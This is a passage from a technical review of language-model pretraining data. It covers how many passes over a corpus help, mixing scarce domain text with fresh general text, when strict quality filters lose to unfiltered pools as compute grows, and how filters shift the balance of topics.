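Developers have used moderate repetition at large scale. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) describes two models trained for four passes over about 570 billion tokens of high-quality web text. The developers chose this over a single pass through a larger, lower-quality corpus because of their own earlier results.

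Repeating better documents more often can work slightly better than repeating every document equally. Fang and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on 138 billion tokens drawn from a corpus with many duplicates. Showing every document about three times gave a score of 40.4, while giving the best documents up to five copies and the worst ones fewer gave 41.2. This method also avoids an all-or-nothing choice between keeping a document and discarding it.

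Duplicates also mean that a model may train on the same text more than once in a single pass, so a developer who counts passes will underestimate the repetition. Near-duplicates made up 33% of the documents in one version of DCLM-baseline and 83% in a version built from 20 times as much of the web.

### Fresh text alongside the repeated text

In the experiments so far, the model trained repeatedly on its whole corpus. Sedova and colleagues repeated only a scarce target corpus and filled the rest of each run with fresh general text. They trained more than 2,000 models from scratch, with 101 million to 805 million parameters. In the main experiments, the target corpus was German web text, cut to between 50 million and 1 billion tokens, and the general text was English.

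If a share $h$ of the training tokens comes from the target corpus, the number of passes over it is

$$r = \frac{h \times \text{training tokens}}{\text{unique target tokens}}$$

The best number of passes over the small corpus rose with the length of the training run and reached 15 to 20. With the 50-million-token German corpus, the best share of German in the training tokens was 9.5% for the smallest model and 1.9% for a 539-million-parameter model. The larger model trained on about five times as many tokens, so both shares equal about 20 passes.

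Sedova and colleagues explain this tolerance for repetition as regularisation, in which updates from fresh English text keep moving the weights away from solutions that only memorise the German. Their version of the effective-data formula counts the general tokens at full value, so the effective-data total keeps growing after the repeated text has stopped contributing.

The number of passes does not have to be exact. In runs with two scarce sources, a wide range of pass counts did as well as the best count would have done with 10% less compute. Each source's share of the mix is still worth estimating. Compared with the best mix found by trial, the paper's formula wasted a median of 26% of the training tokens, while a formula that treats repeats as fresh text wasted 88%.

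*Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026) found much lower limits with a similar design. They repeated code, maths, Wikipedia or medical text one to seven times alongside fresh web text. Loss on held-out maths was lowest at around five passes, and loss on the other three domains was lowest after fewer passes.

The difference may come from how scarce the target text was. In Li and colleagues' runs, unique domain text made up 2.5% to 10% of all training tokens, whereas fifty million German tokens are 0.5% or less of a full run. Twenty passes over the smallest of Li and colleagues' corpora would have filled half the run. When Sedova and colleagues used two target sources, the best number of passes was about 30 for the smallest sets but stayed below 7 for the largest, which is close to what Li and colleagues saw. However, Li and colleagues found that the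 amount of unique text made almost no difference within their narrower range, so scarcity may not be the full explanation.

Experiments with music notation show the effect of fresh text more directly. Researchers trained a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch on general text mixed with music from a corpus of about 300 million tokens, then fine-tuned it on the music alone. In fine-tuning, the loss on held-out music began to rise after about five passes over the corpus. In pretraining with 10% music, it began to rise after 50 to 70 billion training tokens, or 17 to 23 passes. With 5% music, the model made 33 passes in 200 billion tokens, and that was still one of the best mixes.

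Adding 10% or 20% general text to the fine-tuning stage slowed the overfitting, but a model with no music in its pretraining data still did worse than one trained on music throughout pretraining. This suggests that mixing general text into continued pretraining allows some extra passes over the small corpus, though probably fewer than the results for training from scratch imply. The medical recipe that used four passes over a small subset also included fresh general text in each pass.

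### Is cleaner text easier to repeat?

If filtered text could be repeated more times than unfiltered text before further passes stopped helping, that would partly offset the extra repetition that strict filters cause. Li and colleagues give a reason to expect this. They found that the best number of passes was higher in domains where the model reached a lower loss, with a correlation of −0.94. In their mathematical model, each further pass fits more of the real pattern but also more of the random error in the examples. They prove that larger random error never makes the best stopping point later.

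The correlation is weaker evidence than it appears because all the points come from four domains. Maths, for example, may differ from medical text in many ways besides predictability.

In direct comparisons of web corpora, however, Fang and colleagues found that better datasets did not tolerate repetition better than worse ones. Lovelace and colleagues reran their experiments on FineWeb-Edu and estimated $P$ at 0.022, almost the same as the 0.023 for FineWeb as a whole. Filtered web text should therefore be more useful at first but lose value with repetition at about the same rate as less filtered text.

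### When the filter leaves too little

A stricter filter selects better text but leaves less of it, so training repeats it more often. Sedova and colleagues varied the strictness to see whether quality or the number of passes mattered more. They scored the documents in a web corpus with a quality classifier and took the top 1%, 5%, 10% or 20% as the target corpus, which ranged from 26 million to 982 million tokens. They used the full web corpus as the general text. They measured loss on the classifier's training text, which is the kind of text a strict filter selects.

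With the top 1%, the loss started rising early in training unless the target text made up only 10% of the mix. The top 10% could make up as much as 40% of the mix without the model overfitting. With the top 20%, the loss kept falling at nearly every share tested.

The top 5% filter gave the lowest loss up to about 5 billion training tokens, after which the top 10% filter overtook it. By 30 billion tokens, the top 10% had reached a loss of 2.33, while the top 1% was at 2.80.

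The gap is large, but the top 1% was repeated an extreme number of times. It made up 10% of the mix, so training on 30 billion tokens meant about 115 passes over its 26 million tokens, several times the 15 to 20 that worked elsewhere. The result shows that a very small corpus can't support a long run, but not that unfiltered text is better, because the top 10% is still a strict selection. The comparison between the top 5% and the top 10% is more useful to a developer, since the two filters differ only modestly. A trial that stopped before 5 billion tokens would have picked the wrong one of those two.

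The music experiments cut the corpus to 3 million, 30 million or 300 million tokens without changing its quality. They compared mixing music in from the start of pretraining with leaving it until fine-tuning. After 40 billion tokens of pretraining, early mixing helped at all three sizes. From 120 billion tokens on, the gain kept growing for the largest corpus, but for the two smaller ones it shrank and sometimes became a loss.

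In the continued pretraining experiment, a model that had already trained on 180 billion tokens of general text trained on 20 billion more tokens, 1% of them music. With a music corpus of 30 million tokens, this worked better than mixing in the music from the start. With a corpus of 3 million, the model still overfitted.

The number of passes helps explain both results. One per cent of 20 billion tokens is 200 million, or about seven passes over the 30-million-token corpus and 67 over the smallest. An early mix with 0.1% music in a 200-billion-token run also gives about seven passes over 30 million tokens, but it did worse, so the timing must matter too. A small corpus seems to help more when the passes come close together near the end of training.

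The timing of high-quality text in training mattered much less when the text was fresh. Fang and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on 80% RefinedWeb and 20% DCLM-baseline, the higher-quality dataset. The average score was 41.6 whether they mixed the two throughout or saved DCLM-baseline for last.

The open-model project Marin found a clear case of too much repetition. In *High Quality Many Epochs vs. Lower quality fewer epoch*, it compared three corpora by training a 1.4-billion-parameter model on each for 42 billion tokens:

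| Corpus | Unique tokens | Passes |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, smaller selection | about 1.26B | 33 |
| Stack Exchange, larger version | about 20B | 2.1 |
| Web pages resembling Stack Exchange | about 67B | 0.6 |

The web pages gave by far the best results on held-out web text, followed by the larger corpus from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. With the smallest corpus, the loss rose as the number of passes increased.

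The experiment is weak evidence about data quality. Held-out web text favours a model trained on web pages, and the corpora differ in source as well as size. The web pages were also filtered, since they were the top 20% of a larger set. The rising loss of the model trained on the smallest corpus is more convincing, because a mismatch with the test text would not by itself make the loss rise during training.

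### Why the verdicts differ

Lovelace and colleagues' penalty allows a rough comparison of the experiments that repeated a whole corpus. The table applies their ordinary value of $P$ to three of these experiments.

| Small corpus | Parameters | Unique tokens | Passes | Estimated penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aynetdinov and colleagues, strictest filter | 350M | 28B | 3.6 | below 0.001 | Won |
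| Fang and colleagues, top tenth | 12.6B | 25B | 10 | 0.10 | Won with more weight decay |
| Marin, smaller Stack Exchange set | 1.4B | 1.26B | 33 | 0.83 | Lost |

Two of these models are larger than any used to fit the penalty, and 33 passes is twice as many as in the longest run used for the fit, so the figures show only the order of magnitude. Still, the figures differ by a factor of about a thousand, and the results are consistent with that difference. The German model had 80 unique tokens per parameter, so repetition did it almost no harm, while Marin's model had fewer than one unique token per parameter.

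The same estimate puts the penalty for repeating the losing German corpus below 0.002, even at 4.8 passes. Repetition is therefore almost certainly not why it lost, and a better-filtered corpus might have won with the same number of passes.

The equation does not cover mixtures of repeated and fresh text, in which the fresh text raises the limit on repeats. It also leaves out the benefit of better text, which has to exceed the penalty for repetition for the small corpus to be the better choice. A corpus whose filter improves the loss by 0.05 on a single pass can therefore be repeated more times than one whose filter improves it by 0.01.

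In the legal continued-pretraining experiments with Qwen2.5, the penalty correctly predicts which model tolerates less repetition. For each repeat of the 8.4-billion-token subset, the penalty would be about nine times as large for the 14-billion-parameter model as for the 1.5-billion-parameter one, and the larger model did reach its best point sooner. But the penalty's constants come from models that started with random weights. A pretrained model may have less left to learn from each pass, which would lower the best number of passes, while a lower learning rate would slow memorisation and allow more passes.

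## Do more compute and larger models favour the unfiltered corpus?

More compute and larger models do favour the unfiltered corpus in pretraining from scratch. The best filter gets looser as models grow and train for longer, and in small-scale experiments the best choice is eventually no filter. Nobody has shown this in continued pretraining, where two studies that varied model size found that filtering helped the larger models at least as much as the smaller ones. The continued-pretraining runs made at most one pass over the unfiltered text, which is probably too few for it to match the filtered text.

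### The best loss a corpus allows

Mohri and colleagues asked how good a model can get from each corpus if cost is no object. For a corpus $D$, they define the best achievable loss as

$$\mathcal{L}^{\star}(D) = \min_{M,\,N}\ \ell\big(\mathcal{A}(D, M, N)\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the training procedure, $M$ is the number of parameters, $N$ is the number of training steps and $\ell$ is the loss on test text. The researchers looked for the best model size and run length separately for each corpus, so that a small corpus isn't ranked lower merely because a run repeated it too often. In practice, they increased $M$ and $N$ until the improvement levelled off or they ran out of compute.

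A filter only removes text. A perfect learner could ignore useless pages, so it would do at least as well with the unfiltered corpus as with any subset of it. The experiments test how close real training comes to that ideal.

Training on all of Common Crawl would have taken far too much compute, so the researchers randomly sampled 670 million tokens from a 240-trillion-token version of it. They then applied five filters to this sample so that the relative sizes of the corpora stayed realistic.

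| Filter | What it requires | Share kept | Unique tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100% | 670M |
| Stop words | At least two very common English words | 50.4% | 338M |
| Repetition | Few duplicate lines, paragraphs or phrases | 45.3% | 304M |
| English | A high score from a language classifier | 28.2% | 189M |
| RefinedWeb | All of the above and similar rules | 13% | 87M |
| DCLM-Baseline | RefinedWeb's rules, deduplication and a quality classifier | 2.1% | 14M |

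All the test text was English, but only 28.2% of the pool passed the English filter. Much of the noise was therefore probably in other languages, which a model can easily tell apart from English.

Models with 15 million parameters did worse when trained on the pool than on any of the four looser filtered sets, and they showed no sign of catching up even after 100 billion training tokens, or about 150 passes. At 330 million parameters and above, models trained on the pool overtook those trained on all five filtered corpora if training ran long enough, and larger models did so earlier. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on the pool reached the lowest loss in the experiment.

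As compute increased, the unfiltered pool went from the worst corpus to the best. The ranking did not shift steadily from favouring strict filters to favouring loose ones, however. At every level of compute, at least two other corpora did better than the one with only the repetition filter.

Fourteen million tokens is very little text for a model with a billion parameters, so Mohri and colleagues repeated the test with 100 million tokens of DCLM-Baseline, more than the RefinedWeb set contained. The pool and the looser filters still did better when the model was large enough and trained for long enough.

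That answers only part of the objection, because 100 million tokens is still a tenth of a token per parameter. Under the overfitting penalty that Lovelace and colleagues fitted with ordinary settings, each repeat of those tokens would add about 0.23 to the largest model's loss, compared with 0.03 for a repeat of the pool. Tuned weight decay would reduce both figures. The experiment was designed to study training when text is scarce and compute is plentiful, and a strict filter makes text scarcer.

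Scores on three easy question-answering benchmarks showed roughly the same trends as the losses.

### Larger pools take longer to win

If the filtered sets lost because they were tiny, a larger pool should delay the crossover. Mohri and colleagues tested this by enlarging the pool and comparing it with its RefinedWeb subset. They recorded the shortest run in which the pool reached a lower loss than RefinedWeb did at any length. The table shows approximate results for the 1-billion-parameter model.

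| Pool | RefinedWeb subset | Passes over the pool | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 670M | 87M | 1 | 0.7B |
| 2B | 260M | 3 | 6B |
| 10B | 1.3B | 10 | 100B |

An unfiltered pool 15 times larger needed about 150 times as much training to overtake the filtered data. Larger models needed fewer passes to reach this crossover. With 80 million parameters, the unfiltered pool won at its smallest size, but the researchers predicted that it never would at 10 billion tokens. The latest crossover they observed came after about 122 passes. Beyond that, repetition may start to raise the loss before the unfiltered pool can catch up.

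They then extrapolated to the full 240 trillion tokens in two ways. One assumes 600 training tokens per parameter, a ratio taken from the DeepSeek V4 model, and the other assumes four passes over the pool. Both estimates of the crossover are near $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, about 2,000 times their figure for the largest current training runs and ten times the 2030 level in a forecast they cite.

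The two estimates agree on compute but imply very different model sizes. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the first assumption implies about 17 trillion parameters and 42 passes over Common Crawl. The second implies about 170 trillion parameters. The extrapolation also covers a 24,000-fold increase in pool size, and some of the crossing points it relies on were extrapolated from runs that stopped before the crossing. The extrapolation predicts when raw Common Crawl would beat RefinedWeb, not when it would beat the much more strictly filtered DCLM-Baseline.

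Mohri and colleagues list other limits. They trained only dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, and they did no post-training. The full crawl contains more duplicates than a small sample, and newer crawls contain more AI-generated text. They expect filtering to remain important whenever compute is the limiting factor. For continued pretraining, the main limit is that all their models started from random weights.

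### An earlier case from image models

Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) had already argued in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* that how strictly to filter depends on compute. They also trained from scratch, using CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions. Their pool had 128 million image-caption pairs, of which a popular filter kept the 10% whose captions best matched the images.

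After 128 million training samples, the model trained on the filtered set scored 7.5 percentage points higher than the model trained on the unfiltered pool, averaged over 18 tasks. After about 450 million, the model trained on the unfiltered pool scored higher. By then, training had used each pair in the filtered set more than 30 times and each pair in the pool three or four times.

They describe the error after $n$ samples as $an^{b} + d$, where $b$ is negative and lies further below zero for better data. Repetition wears this advantage away. On pass $k+1$, the exponent is

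$$b_{k+1} = b \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{k/\tau}$$

where $\tau$ is the number of repeats that halves it. The exponent started at −0.18 for the best tenth of the pool and −0.10 for the fourth-best tenth. After about four passes, the best tenth was less useful than the fourth-best.

As compute grows, loosening the filter starts to help long before removing it does. For accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, the estimated best choice was the top 10% of the data up to 100 million samples, the top 20% up to 350 million, and the top 30% after that.

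These numbers don't apply to language models. CLIP learns by comparing each pair with the others in its batch, so a pool ten times larger gives a hundred times as many possible comparisons. Goyal and colleagues warn that the crossover might come much later with a larger pool. Mohri and colleagues later saw such a delay in language models, which don't train by comparing pairs.

### Looser filters without any repetition

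Repetition is not the only reason to loosen a filter. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), researchers at Apple found the same trend in language models that never trained on the same page twice. They scored web pages by their similarity to the training questions, not the test questions, of ten benchmarks. They trained models from scratch on the top 3%, 10% or 30% of Nemotron-CC, a 6.3-trillion-token pool, or on all of it.

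The models had 50 million to 6.6 billion parameters and trained on at most 152 billion tokens. Even the top 3% of the pool holds about 190 billion, so no run had to repeat any text. The best share to keep rose from 3% at $10^{20}$ operations to about 10% at $10^{22}$ and 30% at $10^{23}$. The fitted rule, as a percentage of the pool's tokens, is

$$F_{\text{opt}}(C) = 4 \times 10^{-5}\, C^{0.25}$$

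where $C$ is the number of operations. The largest run in the fit used about $6 \times 10^{21}$, so the 30% figure is an extrapolation. The researchers suggest that larger models can learn from noisier but more varied text.

On a second pool, DCLM-RefinedWeb, the best share grew more slowly, as $C^{0.14}$, and reached only 10% at $10^{23}$ operations. Extrapolating both power laws to a best share of 100% gives about $4 \times 10^{25}$ operations for the first pool and $10^{30}$ for the second. The second figure matches the forecast by Mohri and colleagues only by coincidence, because the pool had already passed through RefinedWeb's filtering rules and the test was benchmark accuracy. The estimates for the two web corpora differ by more than four orders of magnitude, which is a good reason not to trust either. The researchers themselves warn that the power law may fail as the share approaches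 100%.

These rules assume that the model grows along with the training run. A developer who continues pretraining has usually already chosen a base model, so only the length of the run can vary. For a model with 6.6 billion parameters, the fitted rule is $F_{\text{opt}} = 0.26\,D^{0.13}$, where $F_{\text{opt}}$ is the best percentage of the text to keep and $D$ is the number of training tokens. That gives about 5% at 10 billion tokens, 7% at 100 billion and 9% at a trillion, so the percentage rises by only about a third each time the run becomes ten times longer.

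In separate runs, the researchers trained 6.7-billion-parameter models for up to 1.4 trillion tokens. The table shows average accuracy on the ten benchmarks that the filter targeted.

| Pool | Training tokens | Unfiltered | Top 10% | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCLM-RefinedWeb | 140B | 56.0 | 62.3 | 6.3 |
| DCLM-RefinedWeb | 1.4T | 63.3 | 66.5 | 3.2 |
| Nemotron-CC | 140B | 59.5 | 64.6 | 5.1 |
| Nemotron-CC | 1.4T | 64.9 | 67.5 | 2.6 |

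Ten times as much training halved the filter's advantage on both pools. The remaining advantage was still large compared with the variation between repeated runs, which had a standard deviation of 0.24 in the shorter setting. The unfiltered text was therefore still well behind after a longer run than almost any continued-pretraining project would have the budget for.

### Why continued pretraining seems to disagree

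Malaquias Junior and colleagues continued pretraining Qwen2.5 models of four sizes and found no sign that the benefit of filtering shrank as the models grew. With increasing model size, the specialised models' lead in perplexity seemed to widen in medicine and accounting and showed no clear trend in law.

The Portuguese results look even more like a contradiction. When Almeida and colleagues gave every model 20 billion training tokens, the filtered corpus led by 4.7 points at 7 billion parameters and by 0.7 at 1.1 billion. Against unfiltered runs of 100 billion tokens, the filtered runs kept their lead only at 7 billion parameters. The unfiltered text therefore came out ahead only with the small model, whereas in the experiments by Mohri and colleagues it won with the large ones.

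The Portuguese comparison doesn't show a crossover as defined here, though, because the filtered runs stopped after two passes. Nobody knows how they would have done if trained on 100 billion tokens.

Several explanations could reconcile the two sets of results. They are interpretations, since no continued-pretraining experiment has tested them against each other.

**Larger models can use a looser filter but would still benefit from filtering.** The two fitted rules from the Apple experiments give a rough estimate of the effect of model size alone. The most efficient runs used a nearly constant 10 to 12 tokens per parameter, so compute grew with the square of model size, and $C^{0.25}$ is equivalent to $M^{0.5}$. Longer training accounts for 0.13 of that exponent, which leaves about 0.37 for size. Going from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters would then multiply the best share of the corpus to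 keep by about 2.3, for example from 5% to 11%.

Malaquias Junior and colleagues compared only a subset with about 14% of the crawl and the whole crawl. A shift in the ideal share from 5% to 11% wouldn't make the whole crawl the better choice. This explains much of the apparent conflict, but not why the filter's advantage seemed to grow with model size in some cases.

The larger models probably did not favour the unfiltered text mainly because the runs made too few passes over it, though this can't explain the result for the small Portuguese model. The legal, medical and accounting experiments ended after one pass over the full crawl, and the unfiltered Portuguese run at 7 billion parameters covered 100 billion of about 120 billion tokens. The 1-billion-parameter models of Mohri and colleagues needed up to ten passes before the unfiltered pool gave better results. In the legal experiments,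 the general models also reached their best scores near the end of their only pass, so they might have improved further with more training.

**The best corpus may depend on whether a study measures loss or benchmark scores.** Mohri and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Saada and colleagues in which filtering with a quality classifier could improve benchmark scores without improving loss on high-quality text. If that is common, filtering will look better in studies that use benchmarks than in studies that use loss. But the Apple researchers measured accuracy and still found that larger models did better with looser filters, and results on Mohri and colleagues' three benchmarks roughly matched the losses, so the choice of metric probably explains little of the disagreement.

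**Narrow tests favour strict filters.** A filter that keeps only legal pages removes little text relevant to a bar exam, but any strict filter removes some text relevant to a broad test. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), a pretraining study, removing a domain's text lowered the exponent relating compute to loss on that domain, so the harm from removing relevant text grew with compute.

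The Apple experiments also support this explanation. After 1.4 trillion tokens from DCLM-RefinedWeb, the filter aimed at ten benchmarks gave a lead of 3.2 points on those benchmarks, but both models scored 44.2 on 39 others. On Nemotron-CC, the same method gained 3.5 points on the other benchmarks, so a filter with a narrow target can also improve results outside it.

This account fits the legal results well but the Portuguese results less well, because the Portuguese test had more than 40 varied tasks and the 7-billion-parameter model improved in every category.

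**A pretrained model has already learned much of what general text contains.** Text that a filter discards may be new to a model with random weights but familiar to one that has trained on trillions of tokens. Larger base models have usually learned more from their original training, so they would learn even less from the discarded text. This would explain why filtering becomes more valuable as models grow.

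LLaMA-2 is hard to fit into this explanation, because it had seen very little Portuguese and still did better with the filtered corpus. Its English training data may already have covered much of the content of ordinary Portuguese pages. Testing this would require comparing base models of the same size that have seen different amounts of general text.

Almeida and colleagues instead suggest that larger models have the capacity to use well-structured educational text, while small ones suffer more from the loss of variety. Their results fit that explanation, but they tested only two sizes, from different model families.

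### Do real projects come near a crossover?

One possible common scale for comparing the from-scratch crossovers with the continued-pretraining runs is the number of unique filtered tokens per parameter, because repeating a filtered corpus stops helping sooner when the corpus is small relative to the model. The filters in the table are also similarly strict, keeping between about 8% and 14% of their pools.

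| Experiment | Parameters | Filtered tokens per parameter | Passes over the unfiltered pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mohri and colleagues, 670M pool | 1B | 0.09 | Pool won after about 1 |
| Mohri and colleagues, 2B pool | 1B | 0.26 | Pool won after about 3 |
| Mohri and colleagues, 10B pool | 1B | 1.3 | Pool won after about 10 |
| Malaquias Junior and colleagues | 14B | 0.6 | Run ended after 1 |
| Almeida and colleagues | 7B | 1.4 | Run ended after 0.8 |
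| Malaquias Junior and colleagues | 1.5B | 5.6 | Run ended after 1 |

If only the ratio mattered, the 14-billion-parameter model would have needed between three and ten passes over the crawl for the unfiltered text to win, and the 7-billion-parameter Portuguese model about ten. These figures may be too high, because larger models also needed fewer passes in the from-scratch experiments. Starting from a pretrained model could raise or lower them. Still, the runs would have had to be several times longer for the unfiltered text to be likely to win.

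Piau, Lotufo and Nogueira (2024) stopped at a similar point in *ptt5-v2*, a continued-pretraining study of T5 models in Portuguese. Their mild filter kept 71% of a web corpus, so one pass over the whole corpus used as many training tokens as 1.4 passes over the filtered version. Models trained on filtered text tended to do better, but the largest difference between the corpora they compared was only about 2 points.

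Most projects have smaller budgets than these. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) lists GAIA, a Portuguese model with 4 billion parameters and about 13 billion tokens of continued pretraining. The Sabiá models, with 7 and 65 billion parameters, were trained on about 10 billion tokens, and the legal model SaulLM-7B on 30 billion. At the upper end, Code Llama's smallest model was trained on 500 billion tokens of code. Ten passes over the Portuguese pool would take 1.2 trillion tokens.

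A crossover is much more plausible when the pool is small. Suppose all the web text a developer can find in a rare language comes to 1 billion tokens. Ten passes over it take 10 billion training tokens, which is an ordinary length for a training run. A filter as strict as RefinedWeb's would leave 130 million tokens, and a run of the same length would repeat them about 77 times. The unfiltered text could well give the better model, though nobody seems to have run the experiment.

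The developer of such a model could also choose an intermediate filter. In the image experiments, the top 20% and then the top 30% became the best choice before the unfiltered pool overtook the top 10%. A large base model can still be worth using with so little text. In from-scratch runs that mixed scarce German text with plentiful English, Sedova and colleagues found that larger models overfitted the German text sooner but reached a lower loss before overfitting.

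## How does the balance of classes and topics matter?

A filter that cuts a corpus to a tenth of its size nearly always changes the mix of topics in the remaining text, which can account for much of the filter's benefit. In from-scratch pretraining experiments with two popular filters, matching only the filtered text's mix of topics and formats reproduced 84% of one filter's gain and 35% of the other's. There is less evidence from continued pretraining, and most of it concerns how much general text to mix with the domain text. Only a few studies have changed the balance of topics directly.

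### Count and share

A class's count is the number of its documents in a corpus, and its share is the fraction of the corpus they make up. Suppose a pool of 100,000 documents includes 5,000 about dermatology. If a filter keeps 10,000 documents, including all 5,000 about dermatology, the class's count stays the same but its share rises from 5% to 50%. A random sample of 10,000 documents would instead keep the share at about 5% and cut the count to about 500.

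The table shows what a model meets in a run that processes 100,000 documents, assuming that all documents are equally long.

| Corpus | Class A documents | Share | Passes | Exposures to class A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool | 5,000 | 5% | 1 | 5,000 |
| Filtered | 5,000 | 50% | 10 | 50,000 |
| Random sample | about 500 | 5% | 10 | about 5,000 |

The share determines how often the model trains on dermatology in a run of a given length, and the count determines how many different dermatology pages it sees. According to the earlier repetition estimates, training on the same text ten times helps as much as training once on 6 to 8.5 times as much fresh text, so most of the tenfold increase in exposures is useful.

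Other classes lose documents as a result. If class B also had 5,000 documents in the pool, and the filter treated everything outside class A alike, only about 263 of them would remain. Class B's share would fall by half, to 2.6%, and its count by 95%. The filter would improve results on a dermatology test, but probably not on a test of class B.

Whether a model is harmed more by too few examples or by too small a share of the data depends on what it has to learn. *Exploring Dataset-Scale Indicators of Data Quality* (2023) reports that image classifiers were harmed by having too few examples of some classes, not by the imbalance itself, and recommends adding to the smallest classes first. In the continued-pretraining runs by Gu and colleagues, however, halving the number of biographies while keeping their share of the data fixed let the model learn more of them. A plausible reason for the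 difference is that many pictures of dogs teach the same category, whereas each extra biography is one more thing to memorise.

### How a model learns proportions without labels

Raw text has no class labels, and next-token prediction never asks the model to name a page's topic. The model still learns how common each kind of text is, because that affects which token is likely to come next. For a model that fits its corpus perfectly, the probability of the next token after some opening text is

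$$p(\text{next} \mid \text{opening}) = \sum_c p(c \mid \text{opening})\; p(\text{next} \mid c, \text{opening})$$

where $c$ runs over the classes. By Bayes' rule, $p(c \mid \text{opening})$ is proportional to the share of the class multiplied by how likely that opening is within the class. The share therefore works like a prior belief about what kind of page this is.

In the dermatology example, the filter changes the prior odds of class A from 1:19 to 1:1. If an opening is 19 times as likely on a dermatology page as elsewhere, a model trained on the pool should give dermatology a probability of 50%, and one trained on the filtered corpus should give it 95%. If the opening is 10,000 times as likely, the probabilities are 99.8% and 99.99%, and the difference hardly matters.

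The balance of topics affects predictions strongly when the context is short or ambiguous, but has little effect when the context makes the topic obvious, as an exam question usually does. For exams, balance should therefore matter mainly because it determines how much practice the model gets on each subject.

### Quality filters also choose topics

In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) measured how far this explains the success of quality filters. Their tool, WebOrganizer, sorts web pages into 24 topics, such as health or politics, and 24 formats, such as tutorials or comment sections. They used a large language model to label sample pages, then trained small classifiers on those labels to sort a 200-billion-token corpus. Topic and format were nearly independent.

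They then studied two filters. FineWeb-Edu's classifier scores educational value, and the DCLM classifier selects text that resembles a reference set made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4. For each filter, they recorded the proportions of topics and formats in the text it kept. They drew random pages from the cleaned corpus in those proportions and trained 1-billion-parameter models from scratch on 29 billion tokens. The training data therefore matched each filter's mix of topics and formats, but not its choice of individual pages.

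| Training text | MMLU | Average of nine tasks | Part of the filter's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaned corpus, no quality filter | 30.3 | 51.6 | – |
| FineWeb-Edu filter | 34.3 | 54.2 | 100% |
| Its topic mix | 32.5 | 52.4 | 29% |
| Its format mix | 32.8 | 52.5 | 33% |
| Its topic and format mix | 33.2 | 53.8 | 84% |
| DCLM filter | 33.4 | 55.1 | 100% |
| Its topic mix | 31.5 | 51.8 | 9% |
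| Its format mix | 31.4 | 52.0 | 16% |
| Its topic and format mix | 32.0 | 52.8 | 35% |

The topic mix alone reproduces less than a third of either filter's gain. The 84% for topic and format together is only 2.2 points out of 2.6, so modest noise in either score would change it a lot. Still, the educational filter seems to work largely by choosing kinds of pages, while the DCLM filter depends more on choosing the right pages within each kind.

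A developer can also choose the mix deliberately. For each set of categories, Wettig and colleagues trained 512 tiny models on different mixtures, fitted a regression to the results and used it to search for the best mixture for two tests, MMLU and the common-sense test HellaSwag. Optimising for MMLU favoured science, history and health, while optimising for HellaSwag favoured hobbies, fashion and above all tutorials.

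A compromise between them raised the nine-task average from 51.6 to 54.6 without a quality filter. The seven tasks that the search had not targeted gained 3.2 points on average. Applying the FineWeb-Edu filter within the same mix raised the nine-task average another 1.6 points, to 56.2. The filter on its own had lowered the HellaSwag score from 57.5 to 56.0, but with the chosen mix the score rose to 62.5.

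### Removing bad text or finding the best

A classifier filter is easy to misread as a device that finds text like its reference set. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, the study that Mohri and colleagues cite on loss and benchmark scores, show that it does something else. A well-trained classifier that separates reference text from pool text ranks documents by the ratio

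$$r(x) = \frac{p_{\text{reference}}(x)}{p_{\text{pool}}(x)}$$

A document scores well if it is more typical of the reference set than of the pool. Suppose type A pages make up 1% of the reference set and 2% of the pool, while type B pages make up 0.1% and 0.01%. Dividing the reference share by the pool share gives 0.5 for A and 10 for B, so the filter ranks B pages higher even though A pages are ten times as common in the reference set.

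Under the same formula, the filter keeps everything above the cutoff, so the kinds of text that survive keep the proportions they had in the pool. If a medical pool has ten cardiology pages for every dermatology page, and both kinds clear the cutoff, the filtered corpus will also have a ten-to-one ratio, whatever the proportions in the reference set.

Nait Saada and colleagues trained 350-million-parameter models from scratch on increasingly strict selections from a web corpus, each large enough to avoid repeating text. Accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, generally rose as the filter got stricter. Loss on the filter's reference set usually fell and then rose. For two of the reference sets, this loss was higher with the strictest filters than with no filter.

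To find out why, they split one reference set into ten parts by classifier score. The classifier had in effect filtered the reference set too, since stricter filters steadily improved the models' predictions of the top-scoring part but greatly worsened their predictions of the bottom part, which looked most like ordinary web text.

They also took the top 20% of the corpus as a reference set, which was large enough to train on. A model trained directly on this set reached 50.1% accuracy. When they instead used the set as the reference for a second classifier and trained on the 1% of the pool that classifier scored highest, accuracy rose to 53.8%.

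They conclude that a quality filter helps mainly by removing bad text at scale, rather than by selecting a tiny set of the best text. The reference-set results support the claim that these filters don't simply imitate good text. The same results are weaker evidence for loose filters, because accuracy mostly kept rising as the filters kept less text. Nearly all the evidence comes from small models on one science test, and none comes from continued pretraining.

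### Equal classes, or the proportions of the target

A developer who wants to control the mix has to decide what to aim for. Equal classes are a natural choice when every class matters equally or when nobody knows what users will ask. With a sample of the target, such as past exam questions, the developer can instead match the corpus to it. Each class then gets the weight

$$w(c) = \frac{\text{share of class } c \text{ in the target}}{\text{share of class } c \text{ in the pool}}$$

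Imagine a million medical pages, of which 80% are about cardiology, 15% about cancer and 5% about skin disease. If an exam divides its questions 30%, 30% and 40% among these topics, dividing each topic's share of the exam by its share of the pages gives weights of 0.375, 2 and 8. Only 50,000 pages are about skin disease, so a corpus with the exam's proportions can have at most 125,000 pages without repeating any. A corpus with equal classes could have 150,000, so either choice leaves most of the million pages unused.

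DSIR was an early method of this kind for language models. Xie, Santurkar and colleagues (2023) tested it in continued pretraining in *Data Selection for Language Models via Importance Resampling*. DSIR estimates the same kind of ratio for each document, but from counts of words and word pairs in the target and the pool, without using classes. It then draws documents at random with those ratios as weights. The researchers continued pretraining RoBERTa on 25 million passages selected from the Pile for each of the eight tasks that Gururangan and colleagues used. Every method had the same training budget, and one control used passages chosen at random.

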